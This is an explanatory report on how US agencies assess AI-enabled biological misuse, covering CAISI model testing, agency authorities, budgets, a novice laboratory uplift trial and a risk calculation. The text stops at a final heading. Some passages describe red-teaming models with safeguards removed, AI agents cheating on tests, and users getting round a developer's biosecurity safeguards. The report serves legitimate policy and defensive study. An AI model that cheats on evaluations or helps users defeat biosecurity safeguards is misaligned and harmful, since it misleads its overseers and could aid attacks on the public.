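# How governments assess AI-enabled biological misuse across agencies, and what authority makes the assessment count

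## What governments need to find out, and which agencies hold the answers

AI-enabled biological misuse is the deliberate use of biology to cause harm with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. To assess the danger, a government has to work out whether someone with access to the AI could do something harmful that the same person could not have managed with other sources, such as the internet. Specialists call this added capability uplift. The danger also depends on whether anyone wants to carry out an attack, what materials that person can get, and how well hospitals and laboratories would respond. Different parts of government hold these facts, under different laws, budgets and secrecy rules.

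The United States has the longest record of trying to bring the relevant agencies together. No single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity, which spans laboratory security, public health and diplomacy as well as AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. President Biden addressed his memorandum on AI and national security, published as the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to the heads of the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Science Foundation and the White House pandemic office, among many others. A White House team of up to 30 people coordinated the agencies' biosecurity work until it dwindled after President Trump returned to office in 2025.

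None of these bodies could do the assessment alone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a Commerce Department office that leads an interagency testing group called the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI can measure the behavior of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose system at or near the highest capability of its time, but its testers do not know which groups are seeking a biological weapon. Intelligence analysts may know who these groups are, but not whether a model would help one get past the point where it is stuck. Health scientists can say how a disease spreads and which treatments work against it, but may never have seen the model.

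### Chatbots and design tools

General-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer questions on almost any subject. Biological design tools are narrower AI models, trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences to predict or design molecules and living systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 50 experts, who distinguished the two by whom they help. General-purpose models may enable more people to attempt harm, because they explain, plan and troubleshoot for users who lack training. Design tools may extend what already skilled people can do.

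Chatbots and design tools call for different evidence. To judge a chatbot, a government needs to know how much it helps beginners and how many beginners have a motive to cause harm, which is partly a question for the police and the intelligence services. A design tool has few dangerous users, so their number matters less than whether the tool could produce something that existing detection systems would miss or existing drugs would fail to treat. Experts in health agencies and defence laboratories can answer that.

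Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up the government's model-testing capacity before joining the research organisation RAND, divides the risk a little differently. In an interview published by RAND (2026), she separated it into uplift towards a weapon, help in getting past controls on materials, and novelty, meaning designs that do not exist in nature. The second category is useful because it brings in the companies that sell made-to-order DNA and the officials who set rules for them, both of whom a tester looking only at a model's answers could overlook.

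How much this matters today is disputed. Some participants in a Federation of American Scientists discussion thought AI could shorten the cycle of trial and error in research. Others replied that biology still depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. If would-be attackers mostly lack information, a good chatbot is a serious problem now, but if they mostly lack practical skill, the danger grows more slowly, at least until automated laboratories can do the bench work. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "the ultimate fears are a ways out" and that there is time to prepare. The line between chatbots and design tools is also blurring, because users can chain the two together, and testing either alone would then understate what they can do in combination.

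### Evaluation, risk assessment, requirement

A model evaluation measures performance, either by giving a model a series of tasks or by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a harmful event is, how bad it would be, and how much the model changes either. A requirement is a stated obligation that someone is responsible for meeting, such as a quantity of vaccine to buy, a standard to meet or a condition that a grant recipient must satisfy.

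People often confuse evaluation results, risk assessments and decisions to act. If testers find that students with a chatbot do much better on a laboratory troubleshooting test than students with only a search engine, that is an evaluation result. To turn this into a risk assessment, analysts have to estimate how many people with a motive to do harm lack that specific knowledge, whether they could obtain equipment and materials, and how soon anyone would notice. Even a firm judgement that the risk has risen obliges nobody to act until an official with the power to do so chooses a response and says who must carry it out.

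In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's researchers determined that its models were close to a "high" level of biological capability, which the company defines as one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI briefed the administration and hosted more than 50 government experts. But OpenAI was assessing its own products against its own threshold. The government could not learn from the finding how many people were likely to misuse the models, and the finding did not require any agency to act.

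The Federation of American Scientists cautioned policymakers against assuming that impressive output means real capability, or that today's bottlenecks will last. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) call for a federal body to set separate standards for risk assessment and for model evaluation. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, so that a given kind of finding would lead to a response that officials had already agreed on.

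On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities determines which models count as "covered". Under that wording, a model with unusual biological ability but ordinary hacking ability could fall outside the review.

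### What each agency knows and can compel

The table lists what each of the main US bodies knows and what it can legally require others to do. It leaves out advice and persuasion, which all of them can use.

| Body | What it knows | What it can compel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce, including NIST | How frontier models perform in tests; technical standards, including those for screening DNA orders | Commerce can restrict exports. NIST, its standards institute, has almost no power to compel and tests models by agreement |
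| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Disease, treatments, laboratory safety, outbreak response | Registration and security in laboratories that hold listed pathogens; conditions on its research grants |
| Homeland Security | Shipments at the border; threats to infrastructure | Seizure of suspect goods; cybersecurity directives to civilian federal agencies |
| Defense | Protection of troops against biological weapons; biological surveillance | Its own forces, and contractors through their contracts |
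| Energy and its national laboratories | Large-scale computing; scientific staff with security clearances | Contractors that run the laboratories; recipients of its grants |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign weapons programmes; the intentions of hostile groups | Very little that bears on AI developers at home |
| FBI | Domestic suspects and plots | Evidence, through subpoenas and court warrants |
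| White House offices | What the agencies report; their budget requests | Agencies, through presidential directives and budget review; private firms only where a law allows it |

Agencies seldom have both technical knowledge and the legal power to act on it. NIST has technical expertise in screening DNA orders and runs a programme on *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, but it cannot require sellers to screen. Border officers can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

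Presidents can pair the two by assigning tasks, and their choices show which risk they have in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 assigns tasks to Defense, the NSA, Treasury, Homeland Security's cyber agency and several others, but none to HHS, which knows most about disease. That makes sense for an order about hacking, but it also means the government created its newest process for examining models before release without giving its main health department a formal role.

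### Where a coordinator's power comes from

Someone has to coordinate these bodies so that they work on the same question. Coordination authority is the legal or delegated power of one office to set tasks, settle disputes or direct resources across agencies it does not run. A coordinator's power can come from a legal mandate, control over money, access to information and the backing of the head of government, but few coordinators have all four.

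A statutory mandate lets a coordinator assign work that an agency may not refuse, and it outlasts the first person to hold the job. CAISI has been trying to get one. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would put the office into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can reorganise the office at will. By November 2026 officials had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

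An agency head who disagrees with a coordinator about a project can accept it in a meeting and then leave it out of next year's budget. Budget certification lets a coordinator formally determine whether an agency's proposed budget is adequate for a shared goal, which can at least expose the omission.

A coordinator can check what agencies say only if it has access to information. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), the order that set up a panel of outside scientific advisers, requires agency heads to supply scientific and technological information when the panel's co-chairs ask for it, but only "to the extent permitted by law". Secrecy rules can still block a request, as can the lack of a security clearance. One of the few people who handled biosecurity at the White House after the cuts was a junior fellow without a clearance. Information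 from companies is harder to get, because developers hand over models voluntarily under the June 2026 order.

A president's backing can make up for much of this for a while. In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), and its four leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a defence under secretary and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them runs a health agency, but the group has made biosecurity one of three areas of AI risk that it wants the scientific advisers to evaluate, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Agencies have good reason to cooperate with it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it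 lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress, in remarks carried by Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. This matters in practice because a president can turn to other priorities, and his successor would have no obligation to support the group.

### Statutes, orders, memoranda and money

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can bind private companies as well as agencies, and it stays in force until Congress changes it, it expires or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It must rest on power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, so it can direct agencies but cannot impose a new duty on a private laboratory without that power. Executive orders are numbered, cite their authority and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to Ballotpedia's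 *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). A presidential memorandum can bind agencies just as firmly and differs mainly in form. Presidents need not number or publish it, and they may keep all or part of a national security memorandum secret.

A weakness of orders and memoranda is that the next president can cancel them alone. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which dealt with AI safety and called for stronger biological safeguards, on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

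Whom a rule covers matters as much as how long it lasts. Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of misuse. The executive branch has designed a screening system for federally funded science, but covering everyone else would take Congress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. AI testing has the same gap, since Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no mandatory licensing. A bill that two House members introduced in November 2026 would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would check the models for cyber threats and for help with biological weapons.

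Apart from some statutes, none of these instruments provides money by itself. A law that authorises a programme permits Congress to fund it, but the money comes from a separate appropriation. Congress normally divides appropriations among twelve annual bills, and the agencies in the table are funded by different ones. One bill covers Commerce and Justice, including NIST and the FBI. HHS, Homeland Security, Defense and the Energy laboratories are each funded by a different bill. An agency may spend money only on purposes Congress has approved for it, so a coordinator who decides that a Commerce finding calls for work at an Energy laboratory cannot simply transfer Commerce funds to pay for it.

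A president who wants quick results therefore has to look for money that already exists. In his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave his budget office 30 days to find out whether any grant programme had funds to spare for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities. He also told Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service noted that the department had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Biosecurity spending is also hard to track. The Council on Strategic Risks added it up across several departments and found that it peaked in 2024 and then fell slightly, but said that programme cuts and reorganisations had made the budgets harder to read.

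### From test to review

An assessment must pass through six stages to change anything. Testers measure what a model can do. Analysts judge what the result means for the risk, using intelligence and health evidence that the testers lack. An official with the authority to do so turns the judgement into a requirement. Congress, or an agency with available money, funds it. Someone enforces it through a contract, a grant condition or a regulation. Finally, the agencies review the earlier judgement against newer models. This review is easy to neglect and has the shortest deadline. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists discussion observed that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used AI models from 2022.

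## Testing AI models for biological misuse capability

A US government test of a frontier model starts with a negotiation, because no law requires the developer to hand the model over. CAISI signs an agreement with the company, receives a version of the model and tests it, sometimes with experts from other agencies. It then shares its findings with the company and the agencies.

### Getting access to the model

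OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with CAISI in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson called the revised OpenAI and Anthropic documents memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda normally record what two parties intend to do without giving either a way to enforce it.

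Under the agreements, government evaluators can test a model before and after its release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. NIST did not break the total down by subject, so it is unclear how many dealt with biology.

The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters, called safety classifiers, may block others. If testers used only that version, a low score might mean that the refusals had worked. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Results from these versions show what the model could contribute if someone stole it or defeated its protections. Testers also need to examine the public version to learn how well the protections work.

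Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI can test these open-weight models without an agreement. NIST reported that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But without an agreement, CAISI cannot start testing until the weights are public, and nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded.

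### Questions, tasks and expert red-teaming

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose answers are scored. Testers can run the same benchmark on dozens of models and compare the scores. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. A score like this is good evidence that a model can supply expert information, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could ask for the right information or use it.

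A benchmark loses value once models have trained on its questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on familiar questions without having the general ability the questions should measure. Scale and CAISI announced a partnership in February 2025 and published their first joint benchmark 20 months later, in October 2026. That is slow, given that companies release new models every few months. The benchmark has 600 questions on chemistry, the subject the government chose to start with. Models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds.

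Marking is also slow, because only a specialist can judge a long written answer about laboratory work. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried using software to mark answers, but concluded that they needed a more rigorous study of its accuracy before they could say how well it worked. One difficulty was writing a marking scheme that accounts for the order of steps, since an answer can contain every correct step and still be useless if the steps are in the wrong order.

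In task tests, the model does a piece of work, such as planning a project or analysing data with software. These tests are closer to real use than questions are, but harder to score. Evaluators usually check the final result, which can hide a serious mistake along the way, as the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explained in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents (models that carry out many steps without human prompting) act in the real world. Agents can also cheat on tests, a problem CAISI has discussed on its research blog.

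In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely and try to get dangerous help from it, as a capable attacker might. They can follow up on vague answers and notice combinations that benchmark writers did not foresee. One success proves that the model can give a certain kind of help, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another expert with more time might have succeeded. Red-teaming also tends to overstate the danger from beginners, since an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask again.

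Of these methods, only human trials measure uplift directly. They are also the slowest, and for ethical reasons the participants have to work on harmless substitutes for biological threats.

### Classified work and the report back

Some tests rely on secret information. If intelligence officers know where a hostile group got stuck, testers can check whether a model would have solved that problem, but they cannot publish the question. The May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, but CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, and NIST does not say who leads the classified ones on biology. For hacking, by contrast, Executive Order 14409 gives the director of the NSA control over which models count as "covered", and NIST is only consulted on the design of the process, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

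Secrecy prevents outside scientists from checking the method. If a developer's staff lack security clearances, they may also learn that their model has a weakness without getting enough detail to fix it.

CAISI reports its findings to the developer, which can then make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", and evaluators from other agencies share their feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The good reasons for withholding a list of dangerous questions do not apply to a general account of the method and the conclusion. Without that account, a health official outside the taskforce cannot tell whether an evaluation was careful or hurried.

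### The TRAINS Taskforce

The AI Safety Institute announced the TRAINS Taskforce on November 20, 2024, with itself as chair. The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from four departments besides Commerce:

- Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- Energy and ten of its national laboratories
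- Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health (NIH)

By May 2026 the taskforce included participants from more than ten agencies, though NIST did not name the newcomers.

Members contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Together they develop tests, carry out red-teaming and assess national security risk. Their work covers biology as well as nuclear and radiological security, chemical weapons, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

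The founding list had gaps for an assessment of biological misuse. It included NIH, which mainly funds and conducts medical research, but not the FBI or the parts of the health department that track outbreaks and buy emergency medicines. Some of them may have joined since. But NIST's current list of the bodies that CAISI works with on evaluations includes Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, but not the health department.

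The founding announcement does not oblige members to contribute. NIST wrote that each member "will lend" its expertise and resources, but it set no deadline or budget, and no penalty for members that contribute nothing. If CAISI asks an Energy Department laboratory for a week of its virologists' time, the laboratory can decline. This arrangement probably works well enough while members are interested and requests are small, but it is a poor basis for testing every important model on a fixed schedule.

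### CAISI's legal basis and budget

The executive branch created CAISI, which grew out of Biden's 2023 order on AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025.

The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would change that. The vote was unanimous, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call. It would also let the commerce secretary study whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the department and what further authority it should have (House Science Committee, 2026). Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have circulated another draft, which would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. That draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*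 (2026). This may make it harder to pass. CAISI's guidelines for developers would remain voluntary under the draft.

CAISI's budget is small. For 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and up to $10 million for work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Associated Press put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the budget of its counterpart, UK AISI. The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to a NIST budget presentation. Obernolte, who sponsored the committee's bill, has said that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

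The same 2027 request would cut funding for NIST, CAISI's parent, by more than half, from the roughly $1.85 billion Congress provided for 2026 to about $800 million, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. NIST's laboratory programmes would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. This matters to CAISI because it develops its guidelines with other parts of NIST. Congress may well refuse, since the 2026 request was similar, at $831.9 million (NIST, 2025), and Congress provided more than twice that.

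CAISI is short of stable leadership as well as money. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Companies may hesitate to share an unreleased model with an office whose leadership and instructions keep changing.

### If a developer declines

A developer that refuses to take part can still release its model. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory preclearance and licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. A developer that does take part gives the government at most 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it, though earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finalised the detailed framework in August 2026 but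 had not published it by September. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it gives companies any other reason to cooperate.

The government has some influence as a customer. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement. Companies that want federal contracts therefore have a reason to accept tests. But the danger from biological misuse comes mostly from models the public can use, and refusing to buy a model does not keep it off the market.

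### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had already taken a four-hour course in using chatbots. The chatbot group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

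Between June and August 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

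The researchers' preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any single task across all participants.

The results leave open whether the chatbots were useful. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the main result ran from roughly a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, which is consistent with the chatbots either hindering participants or helping them considerably.

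Other results favoured the chatbots slightly. In the cell culture task, which required keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The chatbot group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the chatbot group than in the internet group reached the step.

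The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that a chatbot makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, which analysts can use in a wider estimate of risk. The estimate deserves some caution because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It is still more informative than the main result because it uses data from everyone who completed any task.

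The researchers left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers said funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

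### What the participants asked the chatbots

The researchers also examined records of the participants' conversations with the chatbots. People in the chatbot group used the tool, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. The chatbots gave them usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with chatbots placed their first orders for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

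Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots grew less sure that the chatbots were helping, while people without them grew more sure that one would have helped. Heavier chatbot users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. Beginners may need more than four hours of training to get good answers, or better answers might not have helped much with work that people learn by watching.

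The records offer some support for Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, summarised in Pandora Report (2026). She argues that assessments exaggerate how far AI lowers the barriers to biological weapons, and underestimate the importance of tacit knowledge and the difficulty of joining the stages of development together. But more than half of the beginners without chatbots managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. If internet videos can teach some of these skills, tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than she supposes, with or without AI.

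### Why developers' findings look more alarming

Developers set thresholds of biological capability in advance and add safeguards when a model may have reached one. OpenAI's "high" level covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and its "critical" level includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Hong and colleagues cited 2026 reports from both companies among their examples of strong results on knowledge tests.

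Participants in the trial used Opus 4 and still rarely finished the core tasks. This does not show that Anthropic was wrong, because the company acted on the grounds that it could not rule out a serious danger, while the researchers were looking for evidence of an effect. It may be impossible to show either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Which standard of proof a government chooses matters at least as much as the data.

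The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, and the model answers them alone. A beginner may not know what to ask, may fail to notice a wrong answer, and then has to do the work by hand. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, helps separate some of these difficulties because its beginners used chatbots but worked only on computers. They were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of four benchmarks they beat experts who had only the internet. But the chatbots alone often did better than the beginners using them.

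Beginners therefore seem to lose some of a model's ability when they ask it for help, and much more when they move to the laboratory. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on questions and Hong and colleagues measured success in physical tasks, but it suggests that a government should not treat a high benchmark score as a measure of how many more people could cause harm. Developers' own human trials have not answered this question. According to Hong and colleagues, most public studies have tested written plans or information searches, and the few with hands-on work have been short or involved ten people or fewer.

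Some critics object that beginners are the wrong people to study. Trained biologists can judge a chatbot's advice and already have the practical skills, so a model might help them sooner and with more dangerous results. Hong and colleagues acknowledged that their results differ from demonstrations in which AI sped up trained researchers' work. A trial with experts would be harder to run because experts are scarce and the relevant tasks take longer. But a government that tests only beginners could miss this danger.

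The trial also used mostly older models, already available in June 2025, although participants could use GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models released in 2026. The estimate of 1.4 is therefore the best public evidence about an earlier generation of chatbots. Officials should expect it to be too low for current ones, though nobody knows by how much.

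### Biological design tools

Almost all of this testing is done on chatbots. A trial with beginners would reveal little about a biological design tool, because few beginners could operate one. The surest way to check whether a tool's designs work is to make and test them, but nobody should do that with a dangerous design. Evaluators have to rely on harmless designs and computer predictions, then judge how far the results apply to dangerous ones.

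AI tools for biology are improving quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI models trained on genomes had designed complete viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. A fairly small model can do this kind of work if its training data are good enough, so regulators who identify dangerous models by the computing power used in training could overlook it.

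CAISI is the obvious candidate to test design tools. Its remit already includes biosecurity, and it can call on Energy Department laboratories and NIH through TRAINS. Giving the work to another office would split the government's few evaluators, even though users can combine chatbots with design tools. The study that the House committee's bill provides for could recommend any extra authority CAISI would need. A Senate bill described by MeriTalk would require safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats, which would be difficult to design without some testing of the tools.

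CAISI's system suits large companies. The developers in its May 2026 announcement all make general-purpose models, and they have lawyers, security staff and commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Many biological design tools come from universities and non-profit institutes, which often publish them openly as part of their research. This difference is one good reason to govern biological AI tools separately from general-purpose models, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues do in their analysis. CAISI could not sign an agreement with every laboratory that trains a model on protein data. It would first need a way to pick out the few tools worth testing and biologists who could judge them, but its budget barely covers testing chatbots.

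## Combining the evidence into one risk judgement

Test results, intelligence about possible attackers and health evidence each cover only part of the risk from an AI model. Risk analysts usually combine them by putting a number on each part and multiplying the numbers.

### The risk formula

For a single way in which an attack might happen, called a scenario, the risk is the chance that someone attempts it, times the chance that the attempt succeeds, times the harm that success would cause. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, write this as:

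Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

Here P(A) is the probability of an attempt, P(S | A) is the probability of success given an attempt, and C stands for the consequences, such as deaths or economic losses. Analysts work out the product for each scenario and add up the results:

Total risk = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ) × P(Sᵢ | Aᵢ) × Cᵢ

The total is an expected loss, meaning the average harm per year over many years like this one. An attack that would kill a million people but has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year adds one death a year to the total.

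Different agencies supply each term. Health agencies know most about consequences. The chance of success depends on the attacker's skill, including any help from AI, and on obstacles such as the screening of DNA orders, so analysts need model testers, biologists and regulators to estimate it. Estimating the chance of an attempt falls mainly to the intelligence agencies and the FBI. Ezell and colleagues note that most specialists consider this the hardest term to estimate. Experts find it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to give a probability for either.

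Technical evidence is a poor substitute for intelligence on intent. In 2006 the director of the National Counterproliferation Center told Congress that the key questions for intelligence agencies were "primarily not highly technical in nature", in testimony quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He wanted analysts to study what actual adversaries intended and could do. AI companies now have some relevant evidence, but it is hard to interpret because they can see what people ask their models and usually can't see why. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had got round its biosecurity safeguards. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant any harm.

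Analysts can isolate the effect of AI by comparing each scenario with an otherwise identical one in which the attacker also has an AI system. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, proposed this method and divided an attack into six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. His rough judgement was that an attacker is most likely to fail at making and testing the agent. AI that helps with those steps would therefore add more risk than AI that suggests ideas, which are easy to find. Walsh said that nobody had the data to put numbers on the steps, though the trial by Hong and colleagues has since supplied a few.

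### An illustrative calculation

Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Consider a hypothetical attack with four steps. Without AI, the attacker has an independent 10% chance of success at each step, and a chatbot multiplies each chance by the same amount. The last column also assumes a 5% chance of an attempt each year and 10,000 deaths if the attack succeeds. These assumptions are illustrative and describe no real attack.

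| Effect of the chatbot on each step | Effect on all four steps | Chance of completing all four | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.74 times | 0.3 times | 1 in 33,000 | 0.015 |
| 1.4 times | 3.8 times | 1 in 2,600 | 0.19 |
| 2.62 times | 47 times | 1 in 210 | 2.4 |

The second column is the first raised to the fourth power, so a modest benefit at each step becomes a large one over the whole attack, and a moderately wide range becomes a very wide one. An analyst could conclude from the same data that chatbots cut the risk by two-thirds or that they raise it almost fiftyfold.

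The range is also wide because raising 0.74 and 2.62 to the fourth power assumes that the chatbot has the same effect at every step. If its effect varied independently from step to step, high and low values would partly cancel out, and the range for the whole attack would narrow to roughly 1.1 to 14.

A calculation like this can show officials what they most need to learn. If intelligence analysts disagreed over whether the chance of an attempt was 1% or 10%, their risk estimates would differ by a factor of ten. In the table, the uncertainty about the chatbot changes the result by a factor of more than 150, so a larger trial would narrow the estimate more than better intelligence would.

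### From a laboratory task to an attack

The trial does not support the assumptions behind the figure of 3.8, so the figure should not be reported as a finding. Multiplying the chance of success works only when that chance is low to begin with. About 55% of the beginners without chatbots succeeded at cell culture, and 2.62 times 55% is 144%, which is impossible.

The steps are also unlikely to be independent. Someone careful and patient enough to complete one laboratory task will probably do better than average at the next. In the extreme case, anyone who could do one step could do them all, and a chatbot that made success 1.4 times as likely at each step would make success 1.4 times as likely overall, not the 3.8 times expected if the steps were independent.

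The trial also left out some obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding attention. If an attacker has almost no chance of getting past one of these, and a chatbot doesn't help with it, the overall chance of success stays close to zero however much the chatbot helps with other steps.

Real attackers would also differ from the volunteers. An attacker might be more determined, have years instead of weeks, or recruit a trained biologist. Some of these differences would make a chatbot more useful and others less useful, so analysts cannot correct for them by simply raising or lowering the estimate.

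### How two agencies can read one study in opposite ways

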